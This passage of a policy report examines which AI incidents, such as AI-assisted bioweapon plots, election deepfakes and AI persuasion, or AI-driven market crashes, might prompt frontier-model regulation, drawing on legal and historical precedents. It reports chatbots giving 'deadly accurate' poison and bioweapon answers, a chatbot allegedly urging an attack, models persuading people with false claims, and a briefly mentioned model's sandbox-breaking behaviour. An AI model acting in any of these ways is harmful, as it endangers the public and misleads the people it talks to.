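The developer's records could offer a shortcut, but an unreliable one. Developers may keep a conversation for long only if their software has marked it as dangerous, and if the software didn't stop the attacker, it may not have marked the conversation either. The attacker could also have divided the questions among several accounts and companies, or used an open-weight model, which would leave the developer with no records. A company that did find the conversation would have a strong reason not to disclose it, since doing so would connect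 the company to millions of deaths.

A biological attack might lead to regulation without proof that AI caused it, if enough people believed that it did. In May 2025 President Trump paused US research that makes pathogens more dangerous and ended federal funding for such research in China and other countries with weak oversight. His administration had decided that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory, although this was still disputed. But the order came five years after the pandemic began, and it applied to laboratories because a laboratory was the suspected source. If Anyone Builds It argues that few researchers do this work, so stopping it would have required little sacrifice, and that the issue may now be harder to deal with because it has become more political. Suspicion of an AI company could divide people in the same way, particularly if its owner had taken a side in politics.

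### A plot that police stop early

The nearest real case to a biological near-miss became public in September 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes the company as saying it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Barmann's *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (2026) reports that one case involved a foreign military laboratory. Attribution was immediate because Anthropic named its own model. But American police can't raid a foreign military laboratory, and "could support" leaves open whether anybody meant to build a weapon. Anthropic also announced these cases alongside cyberattacks and surveillance (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026), so they had to share public attention.

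An arrest would make a clearer story. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) describes two messages to Claude, sent on 26 and 27 September, in which a woman allegedly threatened to shoot at a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff read them and alerted the police, and officers arrested her before the end of the month. Her case had nothing to do with biology, but the same kind of records would exist as evidence against a person planning to spread a disease.

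Suppose that police in Ohio arrest a 24-year-old man in a rented garage after a supplier reports an odd order. He has made nothing dangerous. His laptop holds four months of conversations in which a well-known chatbot answered most of his questions. The developer's records show that its staff closed his first account in December and told nobody. Within a week, reporters could quote the conversations, senators could ask the company why it had not reported him, and the public could follow the argument without understanding virology.

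*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, though it says it refers credible threats to the police. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release of GPT-5, and that OpenAI nevertheless lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers. If one of the users turned out to have been planning an attack, OpenAI's critics would already have most of their evidence.

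Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded one of its February assessments when it disclosed the lapse. Contractors are unlikely to be terrorists, but if one of them had been planning an attack, the missing filters would have been Anthropic's fault alone.

The developer in the Ohio case would still have a good defence. It could say that its chatbot had repeated information available in libraries and that the man would have failed anyway, citing the Hong trial for both points. Pearl himself thinks that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models. No other country has suffered an AI-assisted epidemic the way Europe had suffered from thalidomide. The case for regulation would be much more persuasive if police found a finished weapon in the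 man's garage.

Failed attacks involving chatbots have so far led to lawsuits but, it seems, not to regulation of frontier models. Quinn's *Man Says ChatGPT Helped Wife Hatch Plot to Poison Him* describes a husband who blames OpenAI for hundreds of conversations in which his wife allegedly planned his murder. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of physical evidence. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes Jonathan Gavalas, who went to Miami International Airport in September 2025 to destroy a truck. His family alleges in a lawsuit that Google's Gemini told him to do it. The truck never came, and he later killed himself. To lead to regulation, a biological plot would have to frighten people more than these cases did. It probably would, because a disease could reach people who had never been near the plotter.

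### A small attack and the anthrax precedent

A small biological attack can look like ordinary illness at first. In 1984, members of a religious commune contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed the restaurants' food handlers, and learned the truth only when the commune's leader accused his own aides a year later. In October 2001, when a Florida newspaper employee fell ill with anthrax, the US health secretary suggested that he might have caught it by drinking from a stream. Somebody had in fact been mailing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and the letters killed five people and made 17 others ill.

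In 2008, nearly seven years after the anthrax attacks of 2001, the FBI named its suspect, Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

Congress acted before investigators had identified who sent the letters. In June 2002, eight months after the first death, President Bush signed a law that required laboratories to register with the government if they held any of a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and required the FBI to screen people who wanted access to them. Laboratories were the obvious place to regulate regardless of who had sent the letters, because the spores belonged to a strain that American laboratories used in research. The law might not have stopped Ivins, who had permission to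 work with anthrax.

Officials could also build on an earlier rule that followed a near-miss. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail order. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. In the counterterrorism law it passed after the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress responded by telling health officials to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens. Harris had harmed nobody, which suggests that a frightening near-miss can produce a binding rule within about a year if a larger bill is already moving. But both laws regulated the people who handled pathogens. An AI-assisted attacker would need materials too, so lawmakers could again regulate the people who handle them.

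### Other parties that lawmakers could regulate

| Party | What people could fault it for | Remedy available |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis firms | Filling an order without checking it or the buyer | Compulsory screening |
| Laboratories and suppliers | Employing the attacker or losing track of materials | Tighter versions of the 2002 law |
| Health agencies | Noticing the outbreak late or running short of vaccines | Money for monitoring and stockpiles |
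| AI developer | Answering the attacker's questions, or closing an account and telling nobody | Testing, safeguards and reports to the authorities |

After such an attack, DNA-synthesis firms would be the most likely target of new rules other than AI developers. They make genetic material to order, and many already check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from firms that do so. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy, and two months later his AI plan called for requiring every institution with federal research money to use firms that screen.

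Compulsory screening has practical advantages over a rule on models. It works whether the attacker learned from a textbook, a university course or a chatbot, including one that runs on an open-weight model. Firms that already screen also have a reason to want a law, because it would make their competitors pay for the same checks. Johnson & Johnson was in a similar position when it asked for tamper-resistant packaging. But screening would not have stopped the 2001 anthrax letters, because the army laboratory already had the bacteria.

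A government could adopt both kinds of rule. The same AI plan called for the government's AI testing centre to evaluate frontier models for biological risks, but it proposed a requirement only for the laboratories. An administration that dislikes regulating AI could do the same after an attack.

### Why a rule on models is ready

Biological weapons appear in frontier AI laws and company policies more consistently than almost any other danger. California's SB 53 counts expert-level help with a biological weapon among its catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act also covers such weapons. The EU's code of practice tells developers of the most powerful models to assess four groups of risk, one of which includes biological weapons. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.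 Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would have officials check before a model's release whether it could help with biological weapons.

Lawmakers find it easy to agree on biological risks. Nearly every country has already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so lawmakers don't have to protect a customer's right to build them. A few people could in principle use such weapons to kill enough people to meet even the high thresholds in frontier laws. Developers can also test for the danger before release by checking how well a model answers questions that normally require laboratory experience.

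Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's general model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations that need more access can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. This resembles the 2002 law, under which the government vets those who need dangerous pathogens and keeps everyone else away from them. Such filters still burden legitimate researchers, but Anthropic recorded about 40 percent fewer biology blocks than with the previous version and says that protection is just as strong. A law could require every large developer to use similar filters and vetting.

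The existing laws would do little about the Ohio plot, however. California requires reports of a catastrophic risk only once it has caused harm, so a developer could close the man's account without telling the state. OpenAI had no legal duty to report its hundreds of users either. A House bill from June 2026 would fill part of this gap by making developers of advanced models report safety incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. After a foiled plot, that would be the easiest frontier rule to pass, because it is short, addresses the obvious question of why nobody told the police, and would cost developers little.

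### Whether a pandemic would speed up AI

A pandemic might have the opposite effect. The 2001 anthrax attacks led the US government to spend heavily on biology, including $5.6 billion that Congress set aside in 2004 for vaccines and drugs against such attacks. The number of laboratories equipped for dangerous pathogens grew, so more people had access to dangerous material than before the attacks. By 2009 government auditors were warning that nobody was overseeing that growth as a whole.

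After an AI-assisted pandemic, developers could offer models that design vaccines, monitor sewage for new outbreaks and screen DNA orders. These offers would be sincere and often useful. Scientists would then see filters that block most biology research as an obstacle to a cure, and would press developers and ministers to loosen them. Meanwhile, Congress would be busy with hospitals and unemployment, as it was in 2020, and companies would keep training larger models.

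Vetted access could preserve these benefits, as it could for the defence of utilities, because a vaccine laboratory could pass a check like Anthropic's in advance and keep working throughout an emergency. But lawmakers would have to set up the scheme before a pandemic, since a health ministry dealing with full hospitals would not have time to vet thousands of laboratories.

The prediction would also change if the attacker were caught alive, or claimed responsibility and published their conversations with the AI. Investigators could then avoid a dispute about origins, and a developer that had ignored its own warnings would face bereaved families in every country. This is the only biological event that could plausibly win support for a halt as well as for tests, but it would require an attacker who was able to start a pandemic and who left the evidence behind through carelessness or pride.

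## Election manipulation with AI

Of the five candidate triggers, election manipulation had drawn the most legislation by late 2026, and nearly all of it regulates political content. The Brennan Center (2024), a policy institute, counted 151 state bills on deceptive election media in the first seven months of 2024, about a quarter of all AI bills. Most concerned deepfakes, realistic imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. The best-known American example is a fake recording of President Biden.

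### The Biden robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. On 20 January 2024, three days before the New Hampshire primary, Kramer emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician sent back two recordings in Biden's voice the same morning and earned $150. The message told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting in the general election.

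The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, describes how the calls were made in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Kramer arranged for the calls to show the number of a local Democrat who was running a campaign for Biden. On the Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of its sister company, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom put some of them onto the phone network.

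In less than a week, the security firm Pindrop analysed the recording and concluded that it was made with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. ElevenLabs had suspended the user's account by 26 January, according to an unnamed source cited in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024).

On 8 February the FCC ruled that an existing law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also covers voices generated by AI. It then fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, which forbids falsifying caller ID to defraud or cause harm. The commission verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. That law applies whatever the call says, so Kramer could have broken it with a human impersonator. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, and to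 check its customers more carefully.

Kramer has avoided most of the consequences. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it. That November a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who had sued, and banned him from doing the same thing nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he refused to pay the voters or the FCC. In June 2026 the Supreme Court said that FCC fines are not binding unless the Justice Department sues to collect them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers* (2026).

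| Party | Part in the robocall | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Wrote the script and ordered the calls | $6 million fine and $22,500 in damages, which he refused to pay; acquitted of all charges |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation | Placed the calls | Settled the voters' lawsuit |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried calls | $1 million penalty; settled the voters' lawsuit |
| ElevenLabs | Made the voice-cloning software | No known penalty; it suspended the account |

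According to the court's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued Kramer and the three phone companies but not ElevenLabs. Yet ElevenLabs had trained the model and ran the service, so it dealt with the user directly. Critics could have asked why a customer was able to clone a sitting president's voice. Blocking clones of candidates' voices would also have been a cheap remedy, like the seals on Tylenol bottles.

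Kramer probably drew the blame away from ElevenLabs by confessing. He told investigators that he had acted deliberately and would not apologise, and claimed he wanted to warn people about AI in politics. If that is true, he staged a warning shot to get AI regulated, and many states then passed laws on political deepfakes.

### What the state laws require

Five states had laws on political deepfakes before 2024, and 25 did after Montana passed one in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* puts the total at 31 by July 2026, including some states whose laws courts had put on hold. The robocall was only one possible cause of this increase. Voice and image generators were also improving quickly, a presidential election was approaching, and legislators are candidates too, so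 deepfakes could hurt them.

Most of the laws require a label. California's label for political committees' advertisements, quoted in WashU Law's *Political Media*, reads "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Minnesota forbids people to circulate unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, even labelled ones, if they intend to injure the candidate or influence the election. Many of the laws apply only for a set period before a vote. Lawmakers added these rules to election codes that already governed campaigns and their advertisements, so the duties usually fall on the people who pay for or distribute the material.

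The Federal Election Commission also relied on existing law, declining in September 2024 to write new rules on AI. It reasoned that its ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate applied whatever technology a campaign used. The FCC proposed requiring political advertisements on radio and television to disclose their use of AI, but had not finished the rules when Donald Trump won the presidency. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that as of June 2026 federal law still did not regulate the use of AI in political advertisements.

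Labels may have little effect. Kuckuk (2025), of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), told Vermont lawmakers that research had not clearly shown that labels work, and that labels have small effects and may hurt the campaigns that use them. Complying may therefore hurt an honest campaign, while a foreign propagandist can ignore the law.

### Free speech

California tried to ban deceptive election deepfakes in September 2024. Christopher Kohls, who had made a video of a cloned Kamala Harris voice mocking her candidacy, sued the state, saying his work was parody. Within weeks a federal judge blocked most of the law. According to NCSL, he found that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but that the law was not narrowly tailored to it. In August 2025 the same judge struck down a companion law requiring large platforms to remove or label such material, because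 federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, concluded that the bans in Texas and Minnesota were legally vulnerable after the first California ruling. Labeling requirements are legally safer because the speaker can still publish the video, and campaigns already have to say who paid for their advertisements.

A law that made every image generator refuse to depict politicians would restrict satirists as well as fraudsters, so lawmakers who regulated developers to stop political deepfakes would have faced much the same lawsuits, and would also have had to fight the companies. A requirement to test models for dangerous abilities would be less exposed to this objection, since it doesn't stop anybody from insulting a candidate.

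### Labels in Europe and Romania's annulled vote

The EU's AI Act reaches a little further up the supply chain. Since August 2026 it has required organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for art and satire. Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, though systems already on the market had until December to comply. This marking duty can bind a developer, as the EU's ban on fake intimate images can, but it concerns content and applies to models of any size.

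The most serious recent case of suspected election manipulation in Europe had little to do with generative AI. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been polling in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign, including a network of about 25,000 accounts that became active shortly before the vote. On 6 December, the Constitutional Court annulled the result. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for some of the promotion that ended up helping Georgescu, which made the role of foreign interference less clear.

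The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok 11 days after the ruling, examining how its recommendation system could be manipulated and how it handled political advertising. TikTok was the obvious target because it had shown the videos to voters and the EU already had a law on large platforms. TikTok's recommendation system uses AI but is not a frontier model, so no rule on testing frontier models would have applied to it.

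### The 2026 midterms

AI was much more visible in the November 2026 American midterms than in 2024. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Much of this content did not disclose that it used AI. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Another deepfake showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a three-way romance with two Democratic congresswomen, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026).

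*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026) describes videos against two Democratic Senate candidates, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and James Talarico in Texas. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, linked them to a Russian network that had targeted Harris in 2024. X removed the original posts, but copies survived. The federal cybersecurity agency, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not answer a request for comment.

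These videos did not need a frontier model. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the one about Brown a "fairly low-tech fake". It falsely attributed claims to Haya Akbik, a former intern of Brown's. Akbik said the episode showed why Congress should regulate "AI slop on the internet". She wanted a rule on content, as legislators usually do. Frontier laws would mostly not cover voice-cloning tools or the apps that make fake nude images, and they would do nothing about a video edited by hand.

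Frontier developers' chatbots did play some part. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Brennan Center tests in which chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. It also describes how OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets worldwide. OpenAI, like Anthropic in its report on Chinese hackers, appeared as the one that caught the culprits.

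There is little evidence that any of this changed votes. Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, studied six races in five states and estimated that one in nine posts about them came from inauthentic accounts. But real users accounted for 99.8 percent of views on X, and the researchers could not say whether these accounts had influenced the campaigns (UA.News, *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states*, 2026). Kramer denied that his call had reduced turnout, noting that Biden won New Hampshire by a wide margin as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024). The margin doesn't prove that nobody stayed at home because of the call, but it meant that no losing candidate could blame the call for the result and demand a stronger law.

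Voters may have been willing to go further than their legislators. Jungherr and colleagues found that reading about deceptive campaigns made Americans more likely to support halting AI development. But no one had written a frontier-model bill with elections in mind, while states could easily copy labelling bills from one another.

### Persuasion by the model itself

A developer would find it harder to avoid blame if its own model persuaded voters in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well models can do this. Most of the researchers were from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the position again. Nobody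 told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
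| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

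In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign could avoid this fading by holding its conversations in the last week before a vote. However, the participants were paid volunteers, and none of the experiments measured how anyone voted.

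Reaching enough people would be harder than persuading them. Suppose a Senate race in a state with four million voters is decided by one percentage point, or 40,000 votes. The losing side would have had to switch just over 20,000 votes to win. If one conversation in 50 switched a vote (an illustrative figure), that would take about a million conversations. At 14 minutes each, they would take one person 117 years of full-time work. An AI could hold them all in an evening, but few campaigns could get a quarter of a state's voters to take part.

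Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics, and warn that the companies behind them could tilt an election by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A smaller incident in August 2024 gives some indication of how officials would react. Five state election chiefs wrote to Elon Musk because Grok had wrongly told users that ballot deadlines had passed in several states. They blamed the company, since no user had tried to deceive anyone, and X began directing election questions to an official website.

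A more serious case might begin with a leaked test result. In August, a developer's staff find that its chatbot gives undecided voters stronger arguments for one party, including some false ones. They postpone the fix until December, and the party wins the Senate by a few thousand votes in one state. The chat logs would show what the chatbot had said but not whom it had persuaded. The developer would have no consultant or foreign government to share the blame. People would also suspect a political motive, because the AI industry already spends heavily on elections. The Standard reports that a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, in a congressional primary.

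The EU could adapt its code of practice, which also lists harmful manipulation among its four groups of risk. American lawmakers would have less to build on, because SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk doesn't cover a swung election, and in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks. A developer could also argue in an American court that its chatbot's political answers are its own speech, like a newspaper's endorsement. A duty to test for political bias and publish the results would be easier to defend than an order to make the model neutral, and it would at least have revealed the August finding before the vote.

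## Financial market disruption caused by AI

A false video can mislead investors, and automated traders may act on it before anyone has checked it. AI could also disrupt markets if a trading agent malfunctioned, or if many firms made the same mistake at once because they relied on the same model. Regulators already have wide powers over banks, brokers and exchanges, so after an AI-driven crash they would probably tighten the rules on those firms first. In Britain and the EU, they can also oversee some of the companies that supply banks, which may one day include AI developers.

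### How AI could disrupt a market

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Trading programs that scan the news appear to have sold within seconds, and other programs reacted to the falling prices. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about $136 billion in a few minutes. It recovered almost as fast once the agency denied the story. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, caused a much smaller dip.

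AI makes such fakes cheaper to produce, but the damage depends mostly on how long people believe them. A false recording of a bank's chief executive admitting to huge losses could do lasting harm, because depositors who rush to withdraw their money can cause a healthy bank to fail. As with election deepfakes, the forger would not need a frontier model, and fraud law already covers the crime.

A failure at Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, shows how a malfunction can spread. On 1 August 2012, Knight began using new trading code but had failed to install it on one of its eight servers. On that server, a reused setting switched on an abandoned function that kept sending orders without recognising that it had already filled them. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fill 212 customer orders,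 Knight sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

An agent built on a language model could fail through poor judgment rather than by following a fixed rule. If a fund told it to reduce risk by the end of the day, it might sell shares, treat the resulting fall in price as a new risk and sell more.

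A shared model could cause a crash even if every firm's software worked as intended. Suppose 20 funds each use a different model, and each day each model has a 5 percent chance of wrongly advising its fund to sell. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more funds sell on the same day is roughly one in 90 million. If all 20 use the same model and follow its advice, the chance is one in 20. Their sales would push prices down, and funds that had borrowed to invest would have to sell more to repay their lenders. The model might then treat the fall as evidence for its advice.

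Real funds use different data and instructions, so their risk lies somewhere between those extremes. But firms can fail together without using identical software. In August 2007, several hedge funds that traded using mathematical models lost heavily in the same few days because they had separately arrived at similar strategies.

### The flash crash of 2010 and the rules that followed

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American mutual-fund company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500. The program set its selling speed by the market's trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, at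 its lowest point. A five-second pause in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and most of the loss disappeared within about 20 minutes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved the first new trading halts five weeks later. More rules followed, including one after Knight's loss.

| Rule | Adopted | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
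| Trading halts | 2010, revised 2012 | Exchanges and other trading venues | Pause trading in a share, or the whole market, after a sharp move |
| Market-access rule | 2010 | Brokers | Automatically block orders that exceed set limits or look like errors |
| Consolidated audit trail | 2012 | Exchanges and brokers | Report every order to a shared database |
| Regulation SCI | 2014 | Exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading systems | Test systems, prepare backups and report failures to the SEC |

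Regulators wanted the audit trail because they had needed almost five months to explain the crash. Their explanation missed Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with contributing to the crash. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would expect prices to fall. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. As with the anthrax letters, officials wrote rules for the institutions involved years before they identified a culprit.

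### Whether the duties reached software suppliers

None of these rules directly binds a company that only writes trading software. A broker may buy the controls that the market-access rule requires, but it must run them itself. Under Regulation SCI, an exchange remains responsible for a system that it hires an outside firm to run. Knight caused its own failure, and the SEC fined it $12 million in 2013 under the market-access rule.

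The closest US attempt to regulate suppliers of trading software came from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets. In 2015 it proposed rules requiring trading firms to keep their source code available for inspection, and it later suggested that suppliers could certify the software they sold to those firms. After strong industry opposition, it withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

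Prosecutors also failed to convict Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built a program for Sarao, of helping Sarao deceive the market. In 2019 the judge threw out one charge and the jury could not agree on the others, so prosecutors dropped the case. Thakkar argued that he had written what a customer ordered and did not know how the customer would use it. The developer of a general-purpose model could make this argument more convincingly, because it would not have written anything for the customer who misused the model.

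In June 2025 the SEC withdrew proposals to extend Regulation SCI to the largest brokers and to require investment advisers to vet their outside suppliers. The withdrawals made American financial regulation less likely to reach AI developers just as banks were adopting their products.

### Official assessments in 2025 and 2026

Regulators admit that they cannot yet measure these risks well. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators for the G20. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports the FSB's warning that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks, and that market correlations were among the hardest to monitor. The FSB (2025) also examined how much financial institutions rely on a few AI suppliers that may be hard to replace.

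The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2026 that firms had not yet used advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that this could change rapidly (Bruce, 2026). The Bank is testing whether AI could make firms sell together in a panic (The Star, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In July, its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that trading firms mostly used autonomous systems for research, coding and surveillance, and not to trade on their own. The Bank is also helping to build a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios, so that central banks can watch how they behave. A crash caused by a shared model would therefore become more plausible if firms let such agents trade.

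Officials worried more about hacking. The week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted to make sure the banks were taking precautions. Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Two weeks later, a group convened by the Bank said British finance was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

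By July the Bank of England was less reassuring. It judged that frontier AI had significantly increased the risk to financial stability, and that banks would have to repair software so often that the repairs could themselves cause outages. With the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), it had already told firms to fix flaws faster and prepare to recover from attacks. Banks are likely to use AI to defend themselves, and the Bank also saw a new danger that this could make them dependent on a handful of frontier developers.

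Bailey also chairs the FSB, and in August he asked G20 authorities to support "safe and responsible model release" (FSB, 2026). This was unusual because supervisors directed nearly all their other requests at banks. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* describes draft guidance under which financial institutions manage the risks of the AI they buy.

### Rules for the banks' suppliers

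The EU and Britain can regulate some of the financial sector's technology suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), regulators can designate a technology company as critical to finance. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) collect financial firms' registers of their technology contracts, then assess how much important functions depend on each supplier and how easily customers could replace it. A supplier can object before they decide. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies.

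Britain gave its Treasury a similar power in 2023. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four designations, all cloud providers, in July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported five more in November. The regulators can demand information from the designated companies, assess how well they would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for them.

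Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that is mainly an AI developer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, are on both lists through their cloud subsidiaries. These designations could matter to other developers because banks can use Claude and OpenAI's models through the big clouds. Regulators can question Amazon if its servers fail and cut a bank off from Claude, but Amazon's designation would probably be little help if Claude started giving bad advice.

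An AI developer may join the EU list before any disaster. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said in December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. He gave no timetable. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

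Designation as a critical third party would place binding duties on a developer, but they would be narrower than those in a rule for frontier models. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that British oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms. A developer would have to show that it could keep serving banks after a data centre failed, but not that its model would refuse to help make a virus. This oversight is also poorly suited to preventing a crash caused by many firms using the same model, because a model can stay online while advising every customer to sell.

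EU regulators have weaker powers over the suppliers themselves. They make recommendations and can fine a supplier that withholds information, but they generally have to act through the banks to stop them using a supplier that ignores the recommendations. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

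### When a financial shock could lead to duties on developers

The precedents mostly support the claim that a financial shock would lead only to rules for the financial industry. Financial regulators can act without a new law, and the firms chose to use the software that failed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at banks and airlines. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion. Although the fault clearly lay with the supplier, members of Congress questioned a CrowdStrike executive but passed no law on such suppliers, and the company is on neither the British nor the EU list of critical suppliers to financial firms.

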